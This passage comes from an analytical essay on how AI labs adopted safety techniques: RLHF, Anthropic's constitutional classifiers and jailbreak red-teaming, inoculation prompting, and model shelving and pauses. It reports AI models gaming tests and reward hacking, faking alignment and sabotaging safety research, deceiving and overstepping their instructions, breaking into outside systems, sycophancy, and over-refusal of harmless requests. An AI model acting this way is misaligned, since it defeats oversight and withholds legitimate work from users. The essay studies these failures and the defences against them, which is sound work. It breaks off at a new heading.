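Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model from step 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, an odd answer scores 1.5 and a plain one scores 1.2. If training has made the odd answer 50 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.39 and the odd answer's total falls to 1.11. If the plain answer's probability hasn't changed, it has no penalty, and its total of 1.2 is now the higher of the two.

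*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores may mean little on other text.

### Goals too hard to write down

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, where the score measures how well the system is doing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered tasks that have no score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and a rough formula may reward behavior that the person who wrote it doesn't want. The paper connected this difficulty with worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

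The researchers had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one that looked closer to the goal. They trained a reward model on these choices while the system practiced. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. The method was practical for the reinforcement learning of the time because people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the systems did.

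Most parts of the method were older. Christiano and colleagues wrote that other researchers had already considered the basic approach, and that their own contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. The formula for turning scores into probabilities dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo rating system used in chess. This fits Kingdon's remark that new proposals are mostly new combinations of old elements.

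Christiano expected that people would have to align advanced AI by evaluating its actions and training it on their evaluations, probably with help from other AI systems. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so few took an interest in the harder problems that would come afterwards. He wanted to start by showing that such training was practical. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

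### From backflips to summaries

The move to language was deliberate. In mid-2017 Christiano built a prototype with Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher behind the first GPT models, but the language models of the time were too weak for the results to justify further work. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was even more convinced that language was the right place to test these methods. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language project with RLHF in 2019. The team had to build much of the software it needed while colleagues were still developing GPT-2.

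The 2019 models summarized texts largely by copying sentences from them. The researchers thought these summaries were fairly poor, but labelers liked them, and the method had trained the models to satisfy the labelers, as it was designed to.

Stiennon and colleagues fixed this mainly by managing labelers more closely. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgments throughout. Labelers then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

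In 61 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those written by the posts' own authors. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from length, since models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for this, labelers still preferred the summaries of the largest model trained on feedback about 65 percent of the time.

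Nobody seems to have urgently needed better summaries of Reddit posts, but summarizing was useful to the researchers because people can judge a summary and no formula does so reliably. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, correlates poorly with human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that they were partly motivated by the longer-term danger of misaligned systems, whose mistakes would become harder to spot.

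Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that RLHF kept assumptions from the control problems its reinforcement learning methods came from. In those problems, such as steering a machine with as little energy as possible, a best solution exists and a higher reward means a better result. Human preferences vary between people and change over time, so there may be no best answer for a chatbot to give, and a higher-scoring answer may not be better.

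### Customers who wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in mid-2020 through its API, an interface that lets developers build a model into their own products. To get good results, customers had to write a request as the beginning of a text that GPT-3 would complete with what they wanted. Christiano later recalled that by then the summarization work was far enough along that RLHF looked ready for production. Some of his team began applying it to the product, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort.

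For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had to ask labelers to invent requests, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably having learned that it didn't follow them. As with the payroll computer in the 1972 article, the product helped to reveal the problem. The resemblance is only partial, since developers applying for access had described what they wanted to build, and labelers wrote some of their requests to match. But OpenAI could properly measure the demand for a model that follows instructions only after it had offered one that tried to follow them.

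OpenAI began a trial of an early InstructGPT model in January 2021 and used the requests customers sent it to train later versions. On January 27, 2022, it made InstructGPT models the default in its API. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike wrote that the company had used "an existing technique" and had for the first time applied its alignment research to a product.

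Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, against GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, a model that only imitated demonstrations, and GPT-3 models trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in every case, including 78 percent of the time against FLAN and 79 percent against T0. The ordinary picture of adoption, in which comparison comes before the choice, does not fit FLAN and T0. Other researchers published them in the second half of 2021, when the trial was already months old, so OpenAI could not have considered them at the start.

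### What the customers actually received

OpenAI's customers were not, strictly speaking, using models trained with RLHF, although many people took the announcement to mean that they now were. The model being trialed in January 2021 had learned only from demonstrations, the first of the four steps. According to a footnote to the 2022 announcement, the models in the API used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one in the paper.

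OpenAI gave the details later that year in an index of its models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, drew attention to them in late 2022. OpenAI had trained the two main InstructGPT models of that year, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, to imitate demonstrations, as well as other models' answers that labelers had rated seven out of seven. This training used human feedback but not reinforcement learning.

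In a 2025 discussion titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused OpenAI of deceiving readers for about ten months. Another thought the company had not explicitly lied but had done little to clear up the confusion. The second view seems fairer, because OpenAI disclosed the difference from the start, but only in a footnote to a post whose main text describes RLHF as the core technique.

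On November 28, 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, the first InstructGPT model in its API trained with full RLHF. ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use a model's suggestions. Chat was a new use for the technique, since it had made up only about 8 percent of the requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

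The correction changes the four dates considerably:

1. RLHF was usable for simulated robots and games by June 2017 and for language models by September 2020.
2. OpenAI's staff knew of the general problem of misaligned goals before they developed the technique. They can't have known that GPT-3 ignored instructions before GPT-3 existed, which puts that problem in 2020 or slightly earlier.
3. No scandal or outside deadline opened the decision. OpenAI had a product on sale and could replace the default model whenever it had a better one.
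4. Lowe led the work on the product, and Leike took over the wider team in early 2021.

RLHF in the strict sense was therefore adopted two years after it became usable for language models, and five years after the general method became usable. That delay is long enough to support the garbage can reading, and the change of problem supports it too. But the technique's backers did much more than wait for a problem to turn up. They had chosen language models as their target years before there was anything to sell, and they worked at the company that sold them.

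### More useful, but only slightly safer

InstructGPT's most striking result was that labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The comparison overstates the technique's benefit a little, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. But labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the individual tastes of the people who trained it.

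On safety the evidence was much weaker.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Labelers' overall preference, both at 175 billion parameters | Preferred 85 percent of the time |
| Invented information in tasks such as summarizing | 21 percent, against 41 percent |
| Truthful and informative answers on a test of common falsehoods | More often |
| Toxic text, when told to be respectful | About 25 percent less |
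| Toxic text, without that instruction | About the same |
| Toxic text, when told to be toxic | Much more |
| Social bias on two standard tests | No significant improvement |
| Sexual or violent content, slurs against protected groups and encouragement of abuse, on customers' requests | No significant improvement; rare in both |

The last row is weak evidence either way, since content that is already rare leaves little room for improvement. The rows on toxic text are more informative. InstructGPT followed instructions, so it became more polite when asked to be polite and more offensive when asked to be offensive. Lowe and Leike acknowledged that this could make the models easier to misuse. Long Ouyang likewise reported progress on helpfulness and truthfulness in a talk summarized in Scale's *OpenAI’s InstructGPT* (2022), but said that harmlessness needed more work.

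As OpenAI used it in 2022, RLHF fitted the commercial problem better than the safety problem, partly because of OpenAI's choices. When a request was potentially harmful, labelers producing the training data put helpfulness first. Only in the final evaluation did they prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, the qualities Ouyang and colleagues described as "what we really care about". The researchers left refusals for later because whether an answer is harmful depends on where and how people use it. RLHF can reward refusals as easily as compliance if labelers rank them higher, so these results don't show that it is unsuited to safety in general.

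A model's behavior also depends on whose preferences it learns. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The researchers had told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model appears to have learned from their ratings to hedge about almost anything, which is one of its known faults. When a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories.

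### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some tasks, including answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a story and translating French into English. They call this an "alignment tax", a loss in performance that comes with making a model behave better. They wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", so developers might leave a very capable system without it.

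The obvious remedy is to raise β, the penalty for drifting, and so hold the model closer to its starting point. This lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the lost abilities on the two reading tests that the researchers used. What worked better was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning, they mixed in ordinary text from GPT-3's training data and added a term to the objective:

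objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(t).

Here t is a piece of ordinary text, π(t) is the probability the model assigns to it, and γ sets how much this term counts. Training now rewards the model for predicting ordinary text as well as for scoring highly with the reward model. The change reduced the performance losses on every test. The model overtook GPT-3 on the story-ending test but still lagged behind it on translation and reading. Labelers liked its answers about as much as before.

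The extra computing power needed was also small. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Labelers' wages added to the expense, but the researchers put the whole cost at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

The policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes revise a proposal until others can accept its drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues did the same in their engineering, explicitly aiming for adoption. Customers also liked the result, an advantage many safety researchers lack, so even a manager who cared only about revenue would have had good reason to approve it.

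### Who was still there to carry it

Several of RLHF's early backers had left OpenAI before models trained with it became the default in the API. Irving had gone to DeepMind, and Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. Amodei, a coauthor of both the 2017 and 2020 papers, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. Tom Brown, another coauthor of the 2017 paper, and Amanda Askell, a coauthor of the InstructGPT paper, also went to Anthropic.

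How much of the know-how left with them is disputed. According to a comment under Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), the team behind the summarization paper had seven members when the Anthropic group left. Four were still at OpenAI in August 2022, and none had gone to Anthropic. Someone replied that this was literally true but misleading, because Amodei had taken many engineers and researchers from other teams who also cared about safety.

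OpenAI kept most of the people who had run the experiments, along with their data and software, so the work could continue under Lowe and Leike. Anthropic gained people who had known the technique from the beginning, and it used RLHF to train its chatbot, Claude. Leike was at DeepMind when he worked on the 2017 paper, and four years later he took over Christiano's team at OpenAI.

John Schulman contributed to both the research and the product. He had developed both the algorithm used in the 2017 robot experiments and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI's researchers used for the summaries and InstructGPT. Manke, writing for the University of California, reports that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In a 2024 interview, Patel introduced him as the leader of OpenAI's work on training models after the initial stage. By January 2025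 he too was at Anthropic, according to Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training*.

RLHF therefore survived the loss of its first champion within the company, much as OpenAI's critic models later survived Leike's departure.

### Would others have adopted it anyway?

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work against critics who thought RLHF had mainly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that others would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, the public could talk to it directly, and the underlying models had improved greatly since GPT-3 without most people noticing.

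Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models and had made ChatGPT a viable product. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive things, and he expected that to be much harder to prevent by training models to imitate examples. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF for its products before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman would have set up RLHF or found something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety.

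Microsoft then released its Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka took it as a natural experiment showing that a product built with the next-best method was close to unusable. But this rested on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. Someone else in the discussion argued that Microsoft had trained it badly, because Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without reinforcement learning, did not. Habryka conceded that poor data might be the explanation.

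Other evidence is better than Bing, though none of it is conclusive. Ouyang and colleagues compared the full method with imitation alone on models of the same size, and labelers preferred the full method about 73 percent of the time. That is a large advantage, but the imitation model was trained only on demonstrations. The models OpenAI sold in 2022 were also trained to imitate the best-rated answers, which makes them a stronger baseline.

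Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002. The newer model was far better at sorting restaurant and shop reviews without examples, and at writing poems that rhymed. When given four examples, it was slightly worse at sorting reviews, with 87.2 percent correct against 91.6. When testers asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average and the older model wrote 23. Scale sold OpenAI the human feedback, so it had an interest in a good result, and the two models may have differed in other ways. The comparison supports Christiano's description of the effect as real but modest. It doesn't cover hostile users trying to provoke a public chatbot, which is where Habryka's argument is strongest.

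The imitation models may also have benefited from RLHF. Leike said that the top-rated answers they learned from came from "a mix of previously trained models", and some of those could have been trained with RLHF. If so, imitation without any RLHF might have worked less well than text-davinci-002 did.

Google and DeepMind were working on the same problem. Google's FLAN was an attempt to teach models to follow instructions, and in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper on a chatbot trained with RLHF. This weakens the claim that only OpenAI and its offshoot were interested. But Irving co-wrote the DeepMind paper, so it isn't independent evidence that people without a safety motive would have chosen RLHF.

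Christiano is probably right that some form of training on human judgments would have reached chatbots anyway, because customers wanted what it provided and several groups were already looking for it. Habryka is probably right that people worried about safety brought it forward, perhaps by a year or two. They also disagreed about how much this mattered. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed about eight to sixteen weeks, but neither had a way to check.

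### What labs use in 2026

The standard recipe was a single sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning for only a few years. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces what replaced it, drawing mostly on technical reports from companies that release their models openly.

In 2024 Meta dropped reinforcement learning when training Llama 3. It instead used a simpler method that adjusts a model directly from pairs of better and worse answers, and used its reward model only to filter answers. Later that year, the training of Tülu 3, an open research model, included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a math answer is right or code works. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its R1 model in January 2025.

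By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics or coding, then combining them into one general model. The general model writes its own answers, and training moves it, word by word, towards what the relevant specialist would have written. DeepSeek and Nvidia each use more than ten specialists. Developers had found that training on all the subjects in a single run tended to improve one ability at the expense of another. Using specialists also lets separate teams work on separate subjects. Other developers, including Microsoft, still train in stages without combining specialists this way.

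Much of RLHF survives in these recipes. Developers still usually begin with demonstrations and continue with reinforcement learning. The new method for combining specialists minimizes the same mathematical quantity as the drift penalty, with a specialist in place of the model from step 1. Human preferences now play a smaller role. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces some of them with a model's judgments. OpenAI was mixing several reward signals by 2025, and that year one of them, users' clicks, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Human preferences probably matter most where no program can check the answer, such as in questions of tone or when to refuse.

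## When the problem comes before the technique

RLHF existed for years before OpenAI had a chatbot to train with it. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse seem to have developed in the opposite order. The company described the danger in 2023, promised stronger safeguards for models above a certain level of capability, and then built the filters. Of all the adoptions at frontier labs, this one should be the most likely to fit the ordinary picture, in which the problem comes before the technique.

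### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic could deploy a level 3 model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to misuse it, and would hold the model back if the safeguards weren't ready.

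Nobody at Anthropic knew how to meet this standard yet. When it announced the policy, Anthropic warned that complying would take "intense research and engineering effort". It expected the limits to start constraining it within a year or two.

However, the policy also named a type of remedy, calling for "classifiers or similar technologies" to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse. A classifier here is a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, and Anthropic was already running one on its chat site, Claude.ai. The policy therefore described the future safeguard partly in terms of a tool Anthropic had, though Anthropic didn't know whether any classifier could withstand determined experts.

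### What Anthropic reused

The new classifiers' name and main idea came from an earlier Anthropic method. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". The model answered a provocative request, criticized its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers used its choices instead of human rankings in reinforcement learning.

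Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, kept the written principles and the use of models to produce training data. But they trained separate models to watch the chatbot, and left the chatbot itself alone. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers list categories of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
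2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by imitating known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers train one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, adding ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't raise too many false alarms.

The classifier for answers has to work while the chatbot is still writing. After each word or part of a word, at position t, it estimates the probability p(t) that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if p(t) passes a set threshold. Its training minimizes

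loss = λL + Σ −[y log p(t) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(t))],

where the sum runs over all positions, y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and L is the ordinary loss for predicting text, with weight λ. If the answer is harmful, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. The classifier therefore learns to raise the alarm early.

Permitted categories matter as much as restricted ones, because without them the classifier would learn to block anything that mentions chemistry. The researchers could also easily extend the system to cover a different danger by changing the written list and generating new data.

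At least five people worked on both the 2022 method and the classifiers, including Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, and Ethan Perez, who helped direct the later project. Anthropic therefore already had the expertise when the policy created a need for it.

### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who gets help with only some of them is likely to fail. In an illustrative model, the researchers assumed that an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, which they may not be in practice, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6 percent.

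Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would produce answers to ten questions about weapons. They estimated that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to, but the researchers traced the result to an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged a problem.

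The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent.

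The two results belong to different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that nobody could have sold, while the affordable version faced only automated attacks in this study. The low refusal rate also depends on the narrow subject:

| Classifier system | Subject | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that people attacked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
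| Practical version, same subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 1.74% |
| Practical version, narrower subject | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
| System of January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% |

The last row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Sharma and colleagues had presented the practical version as viable for deployment. A year later, several of them wrote in that paper that its refusals and computing overhead had "limited the deployment viability of their system."

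### Cheaper versions, and a use for probes

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless out of context. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses but made the system about 50 percent more expensive to run.

They then added a classifier that uses less compute in front of the existing one. It checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the existing classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the new one uses about a third of a unit. It sends on about 10 percent of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation, of which the new classifier accounts for 77 percent. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the new classifier can be oversensitive.

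The next reduction in compute came from interpretability. The researchers replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run. They also combined a probe with the heavier classifier, because the two tend to detect different things. The finished system used one fortieth as much compute as their original single classifier, or roughly one twenty-seventh as much as their version of the 2025 design. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the detail that an unprotected model gives. Experts had gotten such answers to all eight from an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

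Google has done something similar. According to *Exstill* (2026), a survey of how the leading labs screen traffic, a Google probe passes about 8 percent of traffic on to a language model, and the two together outperform the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Researchers had used probes for years, and labs took a serious interest in them as filters once the labs had to check enormous amounts of traffic cheaply. The garbage can reading therefore fits probes better than it fits the classifiers as a whole. But Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05 percent in a shadow deployment, a step short of adoption in which the system scores real conversations without blocking any.

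An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of how false alarms affect the people most likely to get them. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked Claude models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none, whether harmless or toxic. These refusals may come from the models' own training rather than a classifier, so they can't be attributed to Anthropic's filters, but they show how much a biologist's experience can differ from the average user's.

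### Switched on before anyone knew

Anthropic turned the classifiers on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months after the policy, without having established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model had stayed below the threshold but had improved on some related tests. The company therefore decided to protect its next top model whether or not it reached the threshold, partly to get practice. When Opus 4 did clearly better on those tests, Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted organizations could apply for exemptions.

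Going by the four dates, the problem came before the technique. Anthropic had defined the problem by September 2023 and had a prototype of the new classifiers in 2024. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did the work to meet the policy's commitments. The decision arose with the launch of a more capable model, which Anthropic could foresee, and did not involve a scandal. The technique was brought to the decision by members of a safeguards research team whose job was to produce it.

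This case fits the usual pattern, except that Anthropic didn't search widely for a remedy. It combined a classifier it was already using with a method it had for turning written rules into training data. The researchers did compare the result with simpler alternatives, such as instructing an existing model to act as a filter, and it performed better on robustness, refusals and cost.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have kept to the threshold if the research had failed. The classifiers were ready, so Anthropic never had to choose between its promise and its launch. The security half of level 3 was a closer test. Eight days before the release, Anthropic dropped protection against sophisticated insiders, the requirement that would have been hardest to meet, but kept the requirement that the classifiers addressed.

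### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic also uses a training method that researchers developed within months of discovering the problem it addresses. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, including cheating. For example, a model that has to make a program pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Developers had known about such shortcuts for years and mostly regarded them as a nuisance.

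In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to slip insecure code into its answers made it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. A control experiment in the paper also suggested a remedy. When the training requests asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. Apparently the model had been learning something about what sort of character it was, and an innocent request changed what it learned.

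In October 2025 two groups turned this into a general method, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behavior, then leave it out when the model is in use. This probably works because the instruction already accounts for the behavior, so training changes the model's default behavior less.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still in capitals, so it had learned the trait that the instruction didn't explain. The method also reduced the wider misbehavior that follows from training on insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested it in four settings, including one with code that cheats on tests, and found that models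 picked up less of the bad behavior while still learning the skill. Instructions that drew out the bad behavior more strongly before training also worked better as inoculations, so developers can use this to choose between instructions in advance.

Anthropic published the most relevant test in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims and sometimes sabotaged safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in chats but not in longer tasks. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied both worked as remedies. A third remedy, an instruction that presented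 cheating as acceptable, reduced the wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated almost all the time.

Anthropic said it was already using inoculation prompting to train Claude, and recommended it as a backstop for shortcuts that get past other defenses. That role makes sense because the method doesn't repair faulty tasks. In April 2026 the company still had to freeze and overhaul its training tasks.

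Here the problem came first, followed by a clue, a method and adoption, all within about nine months. The clue came from an experiment that researchers had designed to understand the problem, so the streams of problems and solutions were never separate. Samuel Marks and Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues, worked at Anthropic, which probably shortened the last step. Anthropic also had little to lose by trying the method, because changing a line in a training prompt takes no extra computing and doesn't threaten launch dates. It would have needed a stronger reason to adopt a safeguard that raised the cost of running every conversation by a quarter.

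### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes a lab finds a problem for which it has no remedy. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

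CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the model's main selling point was that it could do more without human help. Overstepping was therefore a serious defect, because users would be watching the model less.

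The shelving is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, that behavior alone could block a launch. But OpenAI also faced other pressures to shelve the model. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Sam Altman had joined calls for slower development earlier that month, according to a caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The White House lunch at which six companies signed the safety accord took place the next day. The decision was also easier because OpenAI already had new products to sell. Gangwar points out that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. These circumstances make it hard to know how much the promise itself influenced the decision.

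OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the Astra line was delayed by perhaps a month. In December, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from the security company Gray Swan found that the new model cheated in 0.8 percent of test runs across 25 scenarios, less than any other model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent. This suggests that OpenAI fixed much of the problem before launch, but the evidence is indirect, because outsiders never got to test GPT-6.1 Astra and a low cheating rate doesn't show which training change produced it.

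*Exstill* reports that OpenAI also monitors the Astra models for misalignment whenever they use tools in public deployment, which takes significant compute. The monitoring is there in case training has not removed every fault, much as Anthropic uses classifiers because Claude can sometimes be persuaded to do things it should refuse.

### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

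The pause on releases follows the 2023 logic of making the remedy a condition of launch. The 14-day wait is less common. Most safety checks apply before public release, by which time a lab's own researchers may already be using the model to build the next one. A fixed wait gives testers time to find faults before that internal use begins, although two weeks is short if the faults are subtle.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because one company's pause does little to slow its rivals, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. The estimate depends on the assumptions of a model of AI progress, and it measures only the time gained for the world as a whole. Six weeks of security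 work could still help Anthropic considerably if the work succeeds.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training whenever safeguards weren't ready, but nine months later it delayed training anyway. Leadership priorities, the nearest thing a lab has to Kingdon's politics stream, were enough without the promise, though they are easier to reverse than a written rule. This makes it harder to argue that written rules are the main reason labs act on safety.

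### Acting without a worked-out remedy

Kingdon's framework doesn't explain these pauses well, because it predicts change when somebody can join a finished proposal to a problem. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argue that it covers only one common kind of confusion, in which officials have plenty of information but disagree about what it means. In other cases, officials lack the information itself. The paper's example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows the cause, whether the change will last or even what to measure, so specialists can't say which proposals would work.

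If such a problem attracts enough attention, officials still act. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect them to use "ad-hoc solutions", such as restricting a thing until someone shows that it is safe, or copying a measure from another field. They also expect advocates, who have few facts to offer, to appeal to values and emotion, and trusted experts to have unusual influence. The two political scientists wrote about governments, and they say their hypotheses still need empirical testing.

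Their argument fits several cases at AI labs. Anthropic borrowed its safety levels from biology when it had little idea what level 4 would involve, and described the policy as "building the airplane while flying it". It activated level 3 because it couldn't rule out the danger. OpenAI's shelving fits less well, because its researchers had seen the deception in tests and lacked a remedy more than evidence.

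The garbage can model also applies differently to a pause. Holding back an AI model requires no invention or specialist, so it is an option at every launch review. It usually lacks a backer, though, because the people who would lose a launch are at the review, while those who would benefit are scattered. Labs partly make up for this by writing the option down in advance.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger also predict that as data accumulate, people stop asking whether there is a problem and start arguing over what the data mean, often in ways that suit their interests. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, it had far more evidence about its models than in 2023 but found it harder to agree on what that evidence implied. One of its reasons for the change was that test results had been less clear than it had hoped.

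### What a written rule changes

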